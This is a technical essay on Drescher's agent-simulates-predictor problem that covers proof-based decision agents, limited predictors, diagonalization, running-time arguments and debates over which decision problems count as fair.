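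The agent is an "escalating" version of modal UDT. It moves up to the next system each time a search fails, so in later searches it can assume that the earlier systems are consistent. LaVictoire made two conjectures, both false, about simple environments in which the payoff depends on the agent's action and on what such a predictor proves about it. The first was that the predictor would always prove what the agent does, and the second was that the agent would choose the best action assuming the prediction is correct.

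The counterexample to the first conjecture has two actions, a and b:

```
U():
    if A() = a:
        if PA+100 proves "A() = b", return 10
        otherwise, return 0
    otherwise, return 5
```

The agent makes four searches:

1. It looks for a PA proof that a pays 10. If it found one, it would take a, and the payoff could be 10 only if PA+100 had proved the falsehood that the agent takes b. Since PA+100 is sound, this search fails.
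2. It looks for a proof in PA+1 that b pays 10. There is none, because b pays 5.
3. It looks for a proof in PA+2 that a pays 5. There is none, because a pays either 10 or 0.
4. It looks for a proof in PA+3 that b pays 5. This follows at once from the text of U(), so the agent takes b.

PA+100 cannot prove the conclusion of these four steps, because the argument about the first search assumes that PA+100 is sound. Suppose that PA+100 were inconsistent. It would then prove everything, including "A()=b". PA could verify this, since a contradiction is a finite proof, and would therefore prove that a pays 10. The agent's first search would succeed, and the agent would take a. PA+100 can carry out this reasoning too, so if it proved that the agent takes b, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The extra axioms do not help because the environment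 refers to the predictor's own system, so replacing PA+100 with PA+101 in both places would produce the same problem for PA+101.

The environment for the second conjecture exchanges the 10 and the 0, so that a pays 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes b. To take a, the agent would need a PA proof that a pays 10. If one existed, the agent would take a, PA could prove that it did, and PA would then prove that some statement is unprovable in PA+100. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would also prove that PA+100 is consistent, which is impossible. The search therefore fails, the later searches go as before, and the agent takes b for a payoff of 5. A program that always returns a gets 10 in the same environment.

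*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an even simpler environment with the same flaw and no predictor. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that it pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. It takes action 2, although PA is consistent. PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. This is because the agent would take action 1 only if PA proved that it pays 10, and then PA would also prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. The post argues that taking action 1 would not really lead to a payoff of 0, even though the proof of the implication is valid.

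*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests giving the predictor all true statements of a certain logical complexity as axioms. By the oracle lemma, PA+Π1, which is PA plus all true Π1 statements, is enough, because the agent's action depends on which of its searches fail, and each true statement that a search fails is an axiom of PA+Π1. But no ordinary program can list those axioms, which would require a halting oracle. Such a predictor always forecasts correctly because it has more computing power than the agent, as in the cases where the agent trusts the predictor.

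Giving the predictor more proof strength can also benefit the agent. Suppose one environment pays only if PA proves that the agent takes a, and another only if PA proves that it takes b. An agent that always takes a wins in the first, and one that always takes b wins in the second. No modal agent, meaning one whose action depends only on what it finds to be provable, can win in both. PA can prove that if it were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed and the agent would act the same way in both environments. So if PA also proved that the agent takes a in the first and b in the second, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

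A commenter on the PA+100 post observed that the obstacle disappears if the environments use PA+100. The agent can then do one thing if a search succeeds and another if it fails, and PA+100 can prove that the search fails. For n actions and n environments, each rewarding a different action, the commenter believed that an agent can win in every environment if and only if the predictor uses PA+(n−1) or stronger, and sketched an inductive proof.

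### Whether the agent has reason to trust the predictor

In Slepnev's model and in LaVictoire's failure case, the agent's axioms do not prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could therefore argue that the agent is right to two-box. It has no grounds for believing that the predictor reasons correctly, so it has no reason to expect a full box if it one-boxes.

LaVictoire's readers discussed this objection. The reply is that if the agent simply lacked information about the predictor, one would expect it to prove neither "one-boxing yields $0" nor "one-boxing yields $1,000,000". If it had proved that it would two-box, it would trivially prove both. PA proves only that one-boxing yields $0, so the agent definitely concludes that one-boxing would not get it the million.

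The objection is also weaker than it looks, because the agent can check much about the predictor's axioms. LaVictoire's predictor uses only ZFC proofs of up to N symbols. An agent with an unlimited PA search can go through all of them and prove that none ends in a contradiction. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, studies when a sound theory can efficiently prove that adding a given true sentence to it produces no contradiction within n symbols. For one class of theories, Monroe shows that such efficient proofs exist if very weak arithmetic proves that the extended theory is consistent whenever the original is. An axiom asserting the original theory's consistency does not meet that condition, by Gödel's theorem, but proof length is no obstacle to an agent whose search has no limit.

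In the oracle version, the agent does not have to check that the predictor's axioms are consistent. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 statement, so if it is true, it is one of the axioms of PA+Π1. The agent then has a proof of consistency but still two-boxes, so such a proof is not enough. It lacks a proof that the predictor's axioms are sound, or at least that the predictor's forecast about this agent is true.

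Suppose the PA agent also has the axiom "the forecast matches my action". The agent still computes the forecast. If the forecast is two-boxing, the new axiom lets the agent prove that it two-boxes, and hence that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it one-boxes. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves from the text of U() that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it two-boxes. The axiom is false either way. An agent of this design can rely on the forecast, as the ZFC agent does, only while it cannot compute it.

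Whether the million was available also doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for trust. A program that returns 1 without searching for anything gets the million from the same predictor, because ZFC has a very short proof that the program returns 1. The PA agent can verify this by running the predictor on that program, without assuming anything about ZFC's soundness. It can therefore prove that a program that always one-boxes would receive $1,000,000 in its place, and also that it would itself receive nothing by one-boxing.

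## Deciding quickly enough to be predicted

A program that always returns 1 is easy to predict partly because it finishes at once. An agent that reasons about its options could gain some of the same advantage by reasoning for less time. It would then be choosing how long to deliberate as well as how many boxes to take. A commenter on LessWrong explained that the payoff in Drescher's problem depends on more than the final action, because a weak predictor can follow the reasoning of an agent that relies on general arguments but not of one that simulates the predictor.

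### The limited predictor problem

In March 2012 Slepnev described a simpler problem of this kind, the limited predictor problem, and gave Wei Dai much of the credit. Here the predictor does not search for proofs. It runs A() for N steps and fills the large box if A() has returned 1 by then. If A() has returned 2 or is still running, the predictor assumes two-boxing and leaves the box empty:

```
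U():
    run A() for N steps
    if A() has returned 1 by then, let large = 1000000; otherwise let large = 0
    if A() = 1, return large
    otherwise, return large + 1000
```

| | Agent finishes within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that simulates this predictor always finds an empty box. Simulating the predictor step by step requires the agent to trace N steps of its own run, which takes at least N steps. The predictor therefore gives up before the agent knows the forecast. The agent then does better by two-boxing, and gets $1,000.

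A program that returns 1 immediately gets the million for almost any N, but it would also return 1 in problems where that is a mistake. Slepnev wanted an agent that works out the consequences of its actions from the text of the world program and still finishes in time. He allowed it to fail when N is small, because any such agent needs some time to read the problem.

### Reasoning that takes almost no time

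The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* succeeds once N is large enough. With two actions and four possible payoffs, it asks the oracle at most ten questions, two about whether its axioms rule out each action and eight about whether they prove each combination of action and payoff. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent spends time only on writing the questions down. Each question must include the text of U(), which contains N, but even a huge N has comparatively few digits, so the agent's running time has a provable upper limit that grows far more slowly than N.

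If N exceeds that limit, the axioms prove that the predictor's run will reach the agent's answer. The predictor also needs access to the oracle to run the agent's code. The agent can then prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. As in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent takes any action that the axioms prove it won't take, which prevents it from proving other payoffs, so it one-boxes.

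### When the search takes too long

An agent without an oracle has to look for the proofs itself. Suppose it tries every string of bits in order of length until it finds the proofs it needs. Slepnev showed that this agent fails for most values of N.

The reason is that most numbers are algorithmically random, meaning they have no definition much shorter than their own digits. There are too few short definitions to go around, so at most one in 250,000 numbers of a given length has a definition 20 or more bits shorter than its binary digits. The predictor's program has to contain N in some form, which takes about log N bits if N is random (log N, in base 2, is roughly the number of binary digits in N). A proof about the world program has to quote that program, so it is longer than log N bits. The agent has to try all of the roughly N strings of log N bits before it reaches anything longer.

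A random N with 100 binary digits is smaller than 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of 1 to 100 bits, so even at one step per string, the agent passes N steps before it tries its first string of 101 bits. The real proof would be much longer, because it contains the rest of U() and the argument itself as well as N, and every extra bit doubles the search. Choosing a larger random N gives the agent more time but also lengthens the proof, so the agent is still too late.

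Most of this effort goes into guessing the digits of N, which the agent already has in the text of U(). A search that copied this text into every candidate proof would only have to find the rest of the proof. Slepnev infers the running time from the length of the proof by assuming that the agent tries every string, so the argument does not apply to such a search.

### An agent that tracks its own running time

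Some enormous numbers have short definitions, such as 10^(10^(10^10)), whose digits nobody could write out. For cases like this, Slepnev adapted the agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits* to take its own running time into account.

Let L be the length of the longest proof the agent uses in its first search, and let f(L) be a much larger number, such as 10^L. Let g(L) be an upper limit on the time that the agent's whole run takes. The agent then does the following:

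1. It searches for proofs of the form "if A()=a and A() finishes within g(L) steps, then U()=u", starting with the shortest, until it has one for each action.
2. It searches all proofs of up to f(L) bits for one that rules out some action a, on the assumption that A() finishes within g(L) steps. If it finds one, it takes a.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest payoff from line 1.

If N is larger than g(L), the proofs for line 1 are straightforward. An agent that one-boxes within g(L) steps finishes before the predictor stops running it, so the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. By the same argument, an agent that two-boxes within g(L) steps gets $1,000. The agent assumes it will be fast enough, without having to prove this first. It then finds the better action on that assumption and makes the assumption true by returning that action in time.

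One reader asked whether the agent needs to mention its running time at all, since the limit would be implicit in any proof about U(). Slepnev was unsure at first. The reader then realized that without the assumption, the agent has to prove when its own search will end, and being able to prove something does not give it a short proof that it will prove it.

Line 2 protects the agent from spurious counterfactuals in the same way as the oracle agent's rule. The second search allows proofs long enough to combine a spurious proof from line 1 with the genuine one, and the combined proof would rule out an action. No such proof exists if the axioms are sound, so any spurious proof must be far longer than the genuine ones, and the agent finds the genuine ones first.

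This protection takes a lot of computation. Suppose the genuine proofs have 1,000,000 bits. The second search then covers proofs of up to 10^1,000,000 bits, and there are about 2^(10^1,000,000) of those. The whole run, including the time to check each proof, takes at most 10^(10^1,000,000) steps, so we can use that number as g(L). If N is 10^(10^(10^10)), the agent finishes in time, because 10^10 is greater than 1,000,000. If N is only 10^(10^10), it is smaller than g(L), and the agent is not guaranteed to finish. A random N about as large as 10^(10^(10^10)) would not work either, because quoting it would take more than 10^(10^10) bits. L would then be at least that large, and g(L) would again exceed N.

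Slepnev saw this as a natural extension of how proof-based agents work. Such an agent usually asks how the payoff depends on what it returns. It can also ask how the payoff depends on its running time or its use of memory, and then choose those too. In principle it could decide to waste time, or to stop after an even number of steps. The limited predictor problem is an easy case because giving the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff. (Whether a fair test may reward speed at all is disputed.)

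### What a faster search changes

Slepnev's negative result would matter less if the agent had a much better method than trying every string. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published relevant algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI's refutation does the same.

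A 3-SAT algorithm can search for proofs if one can write the condition "this string is a valid proof" as a formula. Suppose checking a candidate proof takes t steps, where t is at least the length of the proof. The best standard encoding uses about t log t variables. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, point out that with this many variables, the search is slower than trying every candidate. They avoid this by dividing the check into short segments and writing a separate formula for each way the checking machine could move around its memory between segments. Solving all these formulas takes at most about 2^(c·t/√log t) steps, where c is a constant.

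For a random N, this matters if the agent can check the proof in time t proportional to log N. The search then takes N raised to a power that shrinks towards zero as N grows, so it eventually takes fewer than N steps. A proof longer than log N is therefore not necessarily out of reach of every search. But Slepnev's argument gives only a minimum length for the proof. If t grows even slightly faster than log N, for example as (log N)^1.1, the formula gives more than N steps when N is large.

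To handle checks of that length, a general search method would need an exponent smaller than about t^0.91. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes basing future results on Stearns and Hunt's 1990 conjecture. That conjecture implies that no general method is that fast, so the refutation alone isn't enough to conclude that an agent would succeed with a random N. Showing this would require an upper limit on how long the agent takes to check the proof it needs, and that proof would now have to cover the running time of an agent that contains the new algorithm.

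Slepnev's result still holds, because it is about exhaustive search and does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis also concerns only the hardest cases of 3-SAT, and nothing shows that the agent's proof is one of them.

The new algorithms would not help with the 100-digit N either. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, for formulas with as many conditions as variables, an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best earlier methods at about 2^420 conditions. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. A thought experiment can use an N large enough for these algorithms to help, but no physical agent could write down such an N if it were random.

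The agent that tracks its running time gains little. In the example with proofs of 1,000,000 bits, the faster search would at best divide the exponent 10^1,000,000 by about 1,800, apart from a constant factor, so the agent would still need an N defined by something like a triple exponential.

### Nesov's diagonal method

The limited predictor gives up on an agent that takes too long. Drescher's predictor can still reason about such an agent and concludes that the agent will two-box. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) proposed that the agent decide before it learns the forecast and suggested a way to keep the forecast unknown until then.

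An agent diagonalizes against a predictor by computing what the predictor expects it to do and then doing the opposite. For any proposed method of deciding whether programs halt, some program can do this, so no method works for every program. Slepnev's rule that an agent takes any action its axioms rule out is a threat to diagonalize against those axioms, which serve as the predictor.

Nesov also described a version that needs no oracle. The agent searches for proofs for a limited time and acts contrary to any conclusion it reaches about its own action. If the genuine proofs have length L, the search has to cover proofs slightly longer than 2L, so that the agent can combine a genuine proof of an action's payoff with a spurious one and prove that it doesn't take that action. A commenter objected that raising the limit changes the agent's program, which could make the proofs about it longer.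 Nesov agreed, and said that L must still be an upper limit on the length of the genuine proofs after the programmer writes the new search limit into the agent. Slepnev's agent for the limited predictor problem avoids this difficulty by setting its second search limit after it finds the first proofs.

In Drescher's problem, the agent has to avoid learning the predictor's decision as well as its own. Nesov assumed a predictor that fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent spends M steps searching for proofs and two-boxes if it proves that the box is full. If both parties' axioms are sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because the box would then be full, and the predictor would have proved that the agent one-boxes when it actually two-boxes.

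The agent therefore cannot prove "F()=1" within M steps. It may still be able to prove "A()=1 implies F()=1", which is what it needs to see that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma needs to prove only that the other player will cooperate if it does, not that the other player will cooperate.

Dai objected that the agent would learn the forecast anyway. If the predictor fills the box, a record of its calculation is a proof of "F()=1", and an agent that searches far enough will find it. The rule could then only stop the predictor from filling the box. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do. The agent finds the conditional proof early and one-boxes at once, before it could simulate the predictor. The predictor may also be able to work out what the agent does, because such a short run may be simple enough.

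### How far the early decision works

The reply is correct for at least one kind of predictor. Suppose the agent tries payoffs from best to worst, as LaVictoire's agent does, and limits its searches so that its run takes at most R steps. A record of that run is a proof of what the agent does, and its length is on the order of R². Suppose also that the predictor checks all proofs up to that length and fills the box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing.

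The agent can then give a short proof of "A()=1 implies F()=1", because if it one-boxes, the record exists and the predictor will find it. The proof does not require the agent to trust the predictor's axioms, because this predictor does not look for proofs of two-boxing that might mislead it. The agent searches for a proof that it can get $1,001,000 and fails, since acting on such a proof would mean two-boxing after the predictor had proved that it one-boxes. It next finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. This argument assumes that both parties' axioms are sound and that R leaves enough time to find the short proof.

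The numbers can still fit Drescher's description of a more powerful agent. If the agent tries all proofs of up to 10,000 bits, its run takes somewhat more than 2^10,000 steps, and the predictor has to check proofs of more than 2^20,000 symbols. Simulating that predictor could take more than 2^(2^20,000) steps. An agent that can run this simulation gets the million by using only a tiny part of its computing power.

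The problem is harder if the predictor is too weak to check a record of even this short run. The predictor would then need a general argument that the agent one-boxes, and the agent would need to know that the predictor will find that argument. One commenter sketched a self-referential argument using Löb's theorem, but did not work out how long the proofs would be. The ordinary theorem puts no limit on their length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, later proved a version for proofs of limited length. Applying this version to Drescher's problem would also require showing that the agent finds the short proof before any proof that reveals the forecast.

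The proposal also does not explain how the agent should choose M. If M is too small, the agent fails to find the conditional proof, and if M is too large, the agent learns the forecast. A programmer who knows the predictor can choose a suitable value, but Slepnev wanted a theory that needs no special instructions for this problem.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. Nesov answered that he had not proposed a complete decision procedure, but suggested that an agent might try to make every fact unpredictable to itself unless it assumes a particular action, and that this might be what it means to control a fact. But the threat works only if carrying it out would make the proved statement false. A digit of pi does not depend on the agent's action, so the agent could prove the digit and would then have to follow the rule, even if the prescribed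 action was bad.

The first open problem Nesov listed was to analyze Drescher's problem formally and prove that the agent one-boxes and the predictor foresees it. Slepnev thought the idea promising but did not know how to formalize it in general. Part of the difficulty is that the agent has no reason of its own to stop before it computes the forecast and does so only because it is programmed to. In a more general approach, the agent itself would judge, from early and uncertain beliefs about the forecast, that it should not use what it learns later.

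## Whether the set-up is consistent and the test fair

Any search for a better agent assumes that Drescher's problem makes sense and that an agent that leaves with $1,000 has done something wrong. Both assumptions are open to dispute. One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post thought the problem was inconsistent, because we let the predictor foresee the agent's choice when we work out what the predictor does, but treat the forecast as the same whatever the agent chooses when we work out what the agent does.

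These two steps are compatible because the forecast matches the choice the agent makes, and the agent holds the forecast constant only while comparing that choice with the one it rejects. The two finite programs in Slepnev's model fit the description, so the description is consistent. It is less clear which other agents a weak predictor can predict correctly.

### Why the predictor must not simulate the agent

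Simulating a program means carrying out all of its steps, each of which takes the simulator at least one step. Suppose the agent runs for *a* steps and the predictor for *p* steps. If each simulates the other to the end and then does anything further, *a* must be greater than *p* and *p* greater than *a*, which is impossible. In practice, the agent would run the predictor, which would run the agent, and so on, and neither would ever answer.

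This regress starts only when two programs each have to run the other to the end. Two programs can each contain a full description of the other without causing it. For example, a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program.

A predictor that reasons about the agent can skip most of the agent's steps. For example, if a program multiplies two enormous numbers, doubles the result and reports whether it is even, anyone can tell without doing the multiplication that it will report "even". Similarly, the predictor can see that the agent would two-box after either forecast, and conclude that it will two-box. But not every program allows such a shortcut, and an agent could deliberately make sure that its own program doesn't.

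### An agent that does the opposite

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person whom nobody can predict, even with perfect data and even if every choice has a cause. The person meets three conditions:

1. The person chooses rationally between at least two options.
2. The person wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. Picking an option that the predictor did not expect is worth more to them than the whole difference between the best option and the worst.
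3. The person knows what information the predictor has and can calculate everything that follows from it before choosing.

Suppose the predictor's information implies a true prediction that the person will choose a particular option. By the third condition, the person works out the same prediction. By the second, they choose something else, which makes the prediction false and contradicts the supposition. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

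The predictor cannot succeed by expecting this and reversing its forecast, because the person duplicates whatever forecast it finally makes. With only two options, an onlooker who knows the forecast could predict that the person will do the opposite. Scriven answers that the person may want to defeat the onlooker too, and may know what the onlooker knows. However, someone with n options can falsify the predictions of at most n − 1 people at once, so a person choosing between one box and two can defeat only one predictor if the predictors disagree.

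David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person both have time to finish their calculations, even though each one's task grows with the amount of calculation the other does. The argument needs this assumption because a predictor's failure to finish in time shows only that this predictor was too slow, and a person without time to duplicate the predictor's calculation can't deliberately do the opposite of what it predicts.

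Let f(a) be the amount of calculation the predictor needs against a person who can do the amount a, and g(p) the amount the person needs against a predictor who can do p. Scriven has to assume that some a and p satisfy both p ≥ f(a) and a ≥ g(p). Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it. They suspect that it rests on an ambiguity. Against any given person, some predictor could do enough calculation, and against any given predictor, some person could. It doesn't follow that two opponents could each do enough against the other, just as there is a larger number for every number, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

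Scriven could instead stipulate that the person may calculate for as long as necessary before choosing. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor should then be allowed the same. If either the person or the predictor ever finished, the other could finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

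The reply succeeds against Scriven's conclusion. His proof shows that a prediction cannot be correct if the person it is about duplicates it and then acts against it. It does not follow that any particular person is unpredictable to everyone.

The reply would also rule out Drescher's problem, which stipulates that the agent has enough computing power to duplicate the forecast, if the predictor had to retrace the agent's calculation. But in the failure case of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, LaVictoire's agent searches for proofs without any limit, and the predictor still finishes within N symbols. This predictor's calculation does not grow with the agent's. Both can finish, and no contradiction follows, because the agent is not designed to act against the prediction.

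Contradicting a forecast of one-boxing earns the agent an extra $1,000, while contradicting a forecast of two-boxing costs it $1,000. An agent that has computed the forecast and cares only about money will therefore two-box in either case, so only a forecast of two-boxing can be correct. The agent would contradict either forecast, as Scriven's person does, only if someone offered it more than $1,000 for surprising the predictor.

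### Whether the predictor can rely on the agent's restraint

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that someone who hears a prediction about themselves might do the opposite. In a discussion with Abram Demski, Kosoy raised this possibility as an objection to Drescher's problem. An agent with much more computing power than the predictor can diagonalize against the prediction by working out what it is and doing the opposite. Kosoy concluded that one cannot assume both that the agent is much more powerful and that the predictor will probably be right the first time they meet.

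Demski had proposed a version in which the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and both think for a while before the agent chooses. The predictor is slower, but it can learn from similar cases and follow the early part of the agent's reasoning. Demski replied to Kosoy that the agent could diagonalize but could also refrain. It has no particular motive to make itself unpredictable, so the predictor has no reason to expect that it will.

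Kosoy is right that a predictor's accuracy depends on which agent it is predicting, so a statement of the problem has to say which agents the predictor can predict accurately. Demski is also right that always doing the opposite of the prediction is a bad policy here, since it can leave the agent with nothing.

Demski's answer is too quick in one respect. An agent that has found the large box full has a motive to contradict the forecast, since taking both boxes is worth another $1,000. A predictor cannot assume that a money-maximizing agent will forgo that money unless something in the agent's program prevents it from acting on what it finds.

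The agent gains by not acting against the prediction because it wants the predictor to foresee one-boxing, whereas a player of rock, paper, scissors, a game of pure conflict, never wants the opponent to foresee a move. *Diagonalization* (2025), by the LessWrong user habryka, considers two players of that game who are each supposed to predict the other perfectly and choose the best response. If one expects rock and plays paper, the other foresees the paper and plays scissors, so the first player's prediction was wrong. At most one of them can succeed. A commenter replied that this difficulty arises only when somebody acts against a prediction, and gave Drescher's problem as a case where the more powerful party should avoid doing so.

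A separate difficulty is that an agent may choose at random. Kosoy noted that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. Scriven observed that someone who picks one of n options at random reduces the predictor's chance of success to 1/n. But a predictor cannot prove that an agent flipping a fair coin will one-box, so the agent does not get the million if the predictor leaves the box empty when unsure.

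### Which problems count as fair

No decision theory can do best in every conceivable problem. Somebody could offer a prize only to agents who follow a theory that tells them to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Failing to win that prize is no evidence against a theory. Decision theorists therefore try to define a class of fair problems, in which a good theory should do at least as well as its rivals.

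Chris Leong (2019), in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how it decides. Leong doubts that this argument extends to Drescher's problem, where the predictor may predict wrongly if the agent's program is too complex.

Four programs illustrate the difference. Suppose that the predictor searches for a short proof of one-boxing and leaves the large box empty if it finds none:

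| Program | Action | Running time | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns "one-box" at once | One-box | Short | $1,000,000 |
| Counts to an enormous number, then returns "one-box" | One-box | Long | $1,000,000 |
| Computes a remote digit of pi and one-boxes if it is even, which it is | One-box | Long | $0 |
| Computes the forecast and takes the action that then pays more | Two-box | Long | $1,000 |

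By the simplest definition, a problem is fair if all agents that choose the same action get the same payoff. The ordinary Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, since one-boxing always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000. Drescher's problem is not. Three of the programs in the table one-box, but one of them gets nothing because the predictor could not tell that the digit would be even.

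A looser definition lets the payoff depend on both the action and the running time. It covers the limited predictor problem, in which the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps, but not Drescher's problem. The programmer can choose the enormous number so that the second and third programs take equally long, and they still get different payoffs. The predictor can prove that the second program will one-box without doing the counting, but the third program's choice depends on a digit that the predictor has no quick way to find. The payoff therefore depends on how easily the predictor can analyze a program, and running time is only a rough measure of that.

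Slepnev's answer to Leong was similar. He had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: game trees with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. None of these classes consists of ordinary programs with limited time, and Drescher's problem doesn't translate into any of them. Slepnev agreed that Drescher's problem doesn't seem fair in spirit, but he hadn't found a satisfactory class for ordinary programs and considered the question open.

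In another reply to Leong, a commenter argued against excluding Drescher's problem at all, because it captures something about real-world bargaining and a theory might solve it without doing worse elsewhere. Excluding it, on this view, would only excuse the failure to solve it. Leong thought that doing well on this problem would mean doing badly on others. The commenter answered that one could combine a theory that is good at problems like Drescher's with one that is good at the rest, by first identifying the problem and then switching to the right theory.

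This argument has a gap because an agent that switches to a theory gets what that theory would have earned only if the payoff doesn't depend on how the agent came to use it. In Drescher's problem, the predictor has to analyze the agent's whole program, including the part that identifies which problem it faces. The combination works if the predictor can follow that part. Otherwise, the agent may one-box and find the box empty.

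Repeating the problem could reduce this dependence on the program, because a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices will eventually foresee a regular pattern whatever code produces it. One of Leong's readers considered the problem fair for this reason. But Drescher's description requires only that the predictor judge a program it has never seen act, which is different from learning from a record.

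### A predictor that penalizes one theory

Requiring the same payoff for the same action excludes Drescher's problem but allows a plainly rigged one. Diffractor (2018), in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, takes the example from another LessWrong user, drnickbone. The agent may take only one of two boxes. A predictor works out which box a particular decision theory, T, would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values that box itself at $10.

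An agent that follows T knows that whichever box it takes will contain no money, so it takes the shiny one and gets $10. Agents that follow other theories can go through the same reasoning, take the plain box and get $1,000.

The plain box pays $1,000 and the shiny box pays $10, whoever takes them, so the problem meets both the first definition and the looser one. Yet a follower of T could not have won by choosing better, because if T had recommended the plain box, the predictor would have put the $1,000 in the shiny one.

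The same predictor can trap an agent that faces the problem repeatedly, estimates what each fixed strategy would earn, and copies the best. Whenever this agent comes to favour one box, the money is in the other, so it ends up taking each box about half the time. Always taking the plain box would then earn a little over $500 per round on average, as would always taking the shiny box, but the agent itself averages about $5. Its estimates of the two strategies are correct, since anyone can check what was in the other box.

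Diffractor therefore suggests a different condition, called regret-free. A problem is regret-free if this strategy-copying agent expects to do at least as well by optimizing for the real problem as by optimizing for any imaginary one and then using the resulting actions in the real problem. No fixed strategy can then do better than the agent, because for any fixed strategy one can imagine a problem that rewards exactly that strategy.

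The penalizing predictor fails this test when T is the agent's own theory. If a delusion made the agent always take the plain box, the predictor would still forecast what the agent would do without the delusion, and the deluded agent would average about $500 instead of $5. The problem passes the test if the predictor forecasts the agent that is actually choosing. Then nobody gets the $1,000, and all agents get $10 or nothing, whatever theory they follow.

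Whether Drescher's problem passes the test depends on which agent's regret one measures. Suppose the strategy-copying agent tries "always one-box" in an accurate model of the whole problem, including the predictor, finds that it pays $1,000,000, and copies it. If the predictor can learn that the agent does this, no delusion would earn the agent more. Drescher's own agent computes the forecast and gets $1,000. If it wrongly believed that the small box contained a bill it would have to pay, it would one-box, and a predictor that knew of this belief would fill the large box, leaving the agent $999,000 better off.

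Diffractor concedes that the condition is not adequate in general. Because it measures only the regret of the strategy-copying agent, a problem can penalize some other theory and still pass. One could measure each agent's own regret instead, but then ordinary games could count as unfair to simple agents. Drescher's problem would also count as unfair to the agent that loses the million, which would excuse its loss.

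### The case for taking both boxes

In the ordinary problem, defenders of two-boxing sometimes imagine a friend who can see into the large box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whatever is inside. The agent in Drescher's problem can work out the contents without such a friend.

A common argument for one-boxing also doesn't apply here. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommends one-boxing because the agent might be the copy that the predictor is running, a possibility Neal allows as an exception. Drescher's predictor runs no copy of the agent, so nothing inside it makes a choice.

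A two-boxer can also explain that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them a full box and offered the two-boxer an empty one. No agent who faces an empty box can get more than $1,000. Leong made a related point about power in general. In some games, other players have a reason to remove anyone who becomes too rational, so greater ability can lead to worse treatment even when it doesn't lead to worse decisions.

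### The case for taking one box

The comparison with the penalizing predictor favours one-boxing. A follower of T cannot get the $1,000 no matter what T recommends, but Drescher's agent could have had the million. Its predictor does not penalize it for its theory or its computing power. An equally powerful agent that one-boxes for a reason the predictor can follow finds the box full, even if it also runs the simulation. A powerful agent can therefore meet the predictor's condition, and would get $999,000 more by doing so than by two-boxing.

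The agent can see from the payoffs alone that being predictable is worthwhile, so it doesn't have to value predictability for its own sake, the way it would have to value alphabetical order to win the alphabet prize. This holds even though the predictor contains no copy of the agent, because the forecast still depends on the agent's decision rule and would change if the rule changed in a way the predictor could recognize.

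The argument for two-boxing compares two actions by an agent whose program is already fixed, and with it the forecast of what the agent will do, while the argument for one-boxing compares programs, or ways of reaching a decision. Someone who designs an agent for Drescher's problem should clearly make it one-box. It is harder to say whether an agent that already exists can reason as its designer would.

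The agent would earn nothing by waiting until it has found the box empty and then taking only that box. An agent that one-boxes in a way the predictor can foresee never finds the box empty. The agent therefore has to decide to one-box for reasons that do not depend on the result of the simulation.

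## Uncertainty about computations, and why it does not remove the problem

An agent that has not yet computed the forecast is uncertain about it, and could treat its own choice as evidence about the forecast. Drescher's argument for two-boxing assumed that the agent assigns probability 1 to a forecast it has computed. If that probability stayed below 1, a full box might be more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and one-boxing could again be the better choice.

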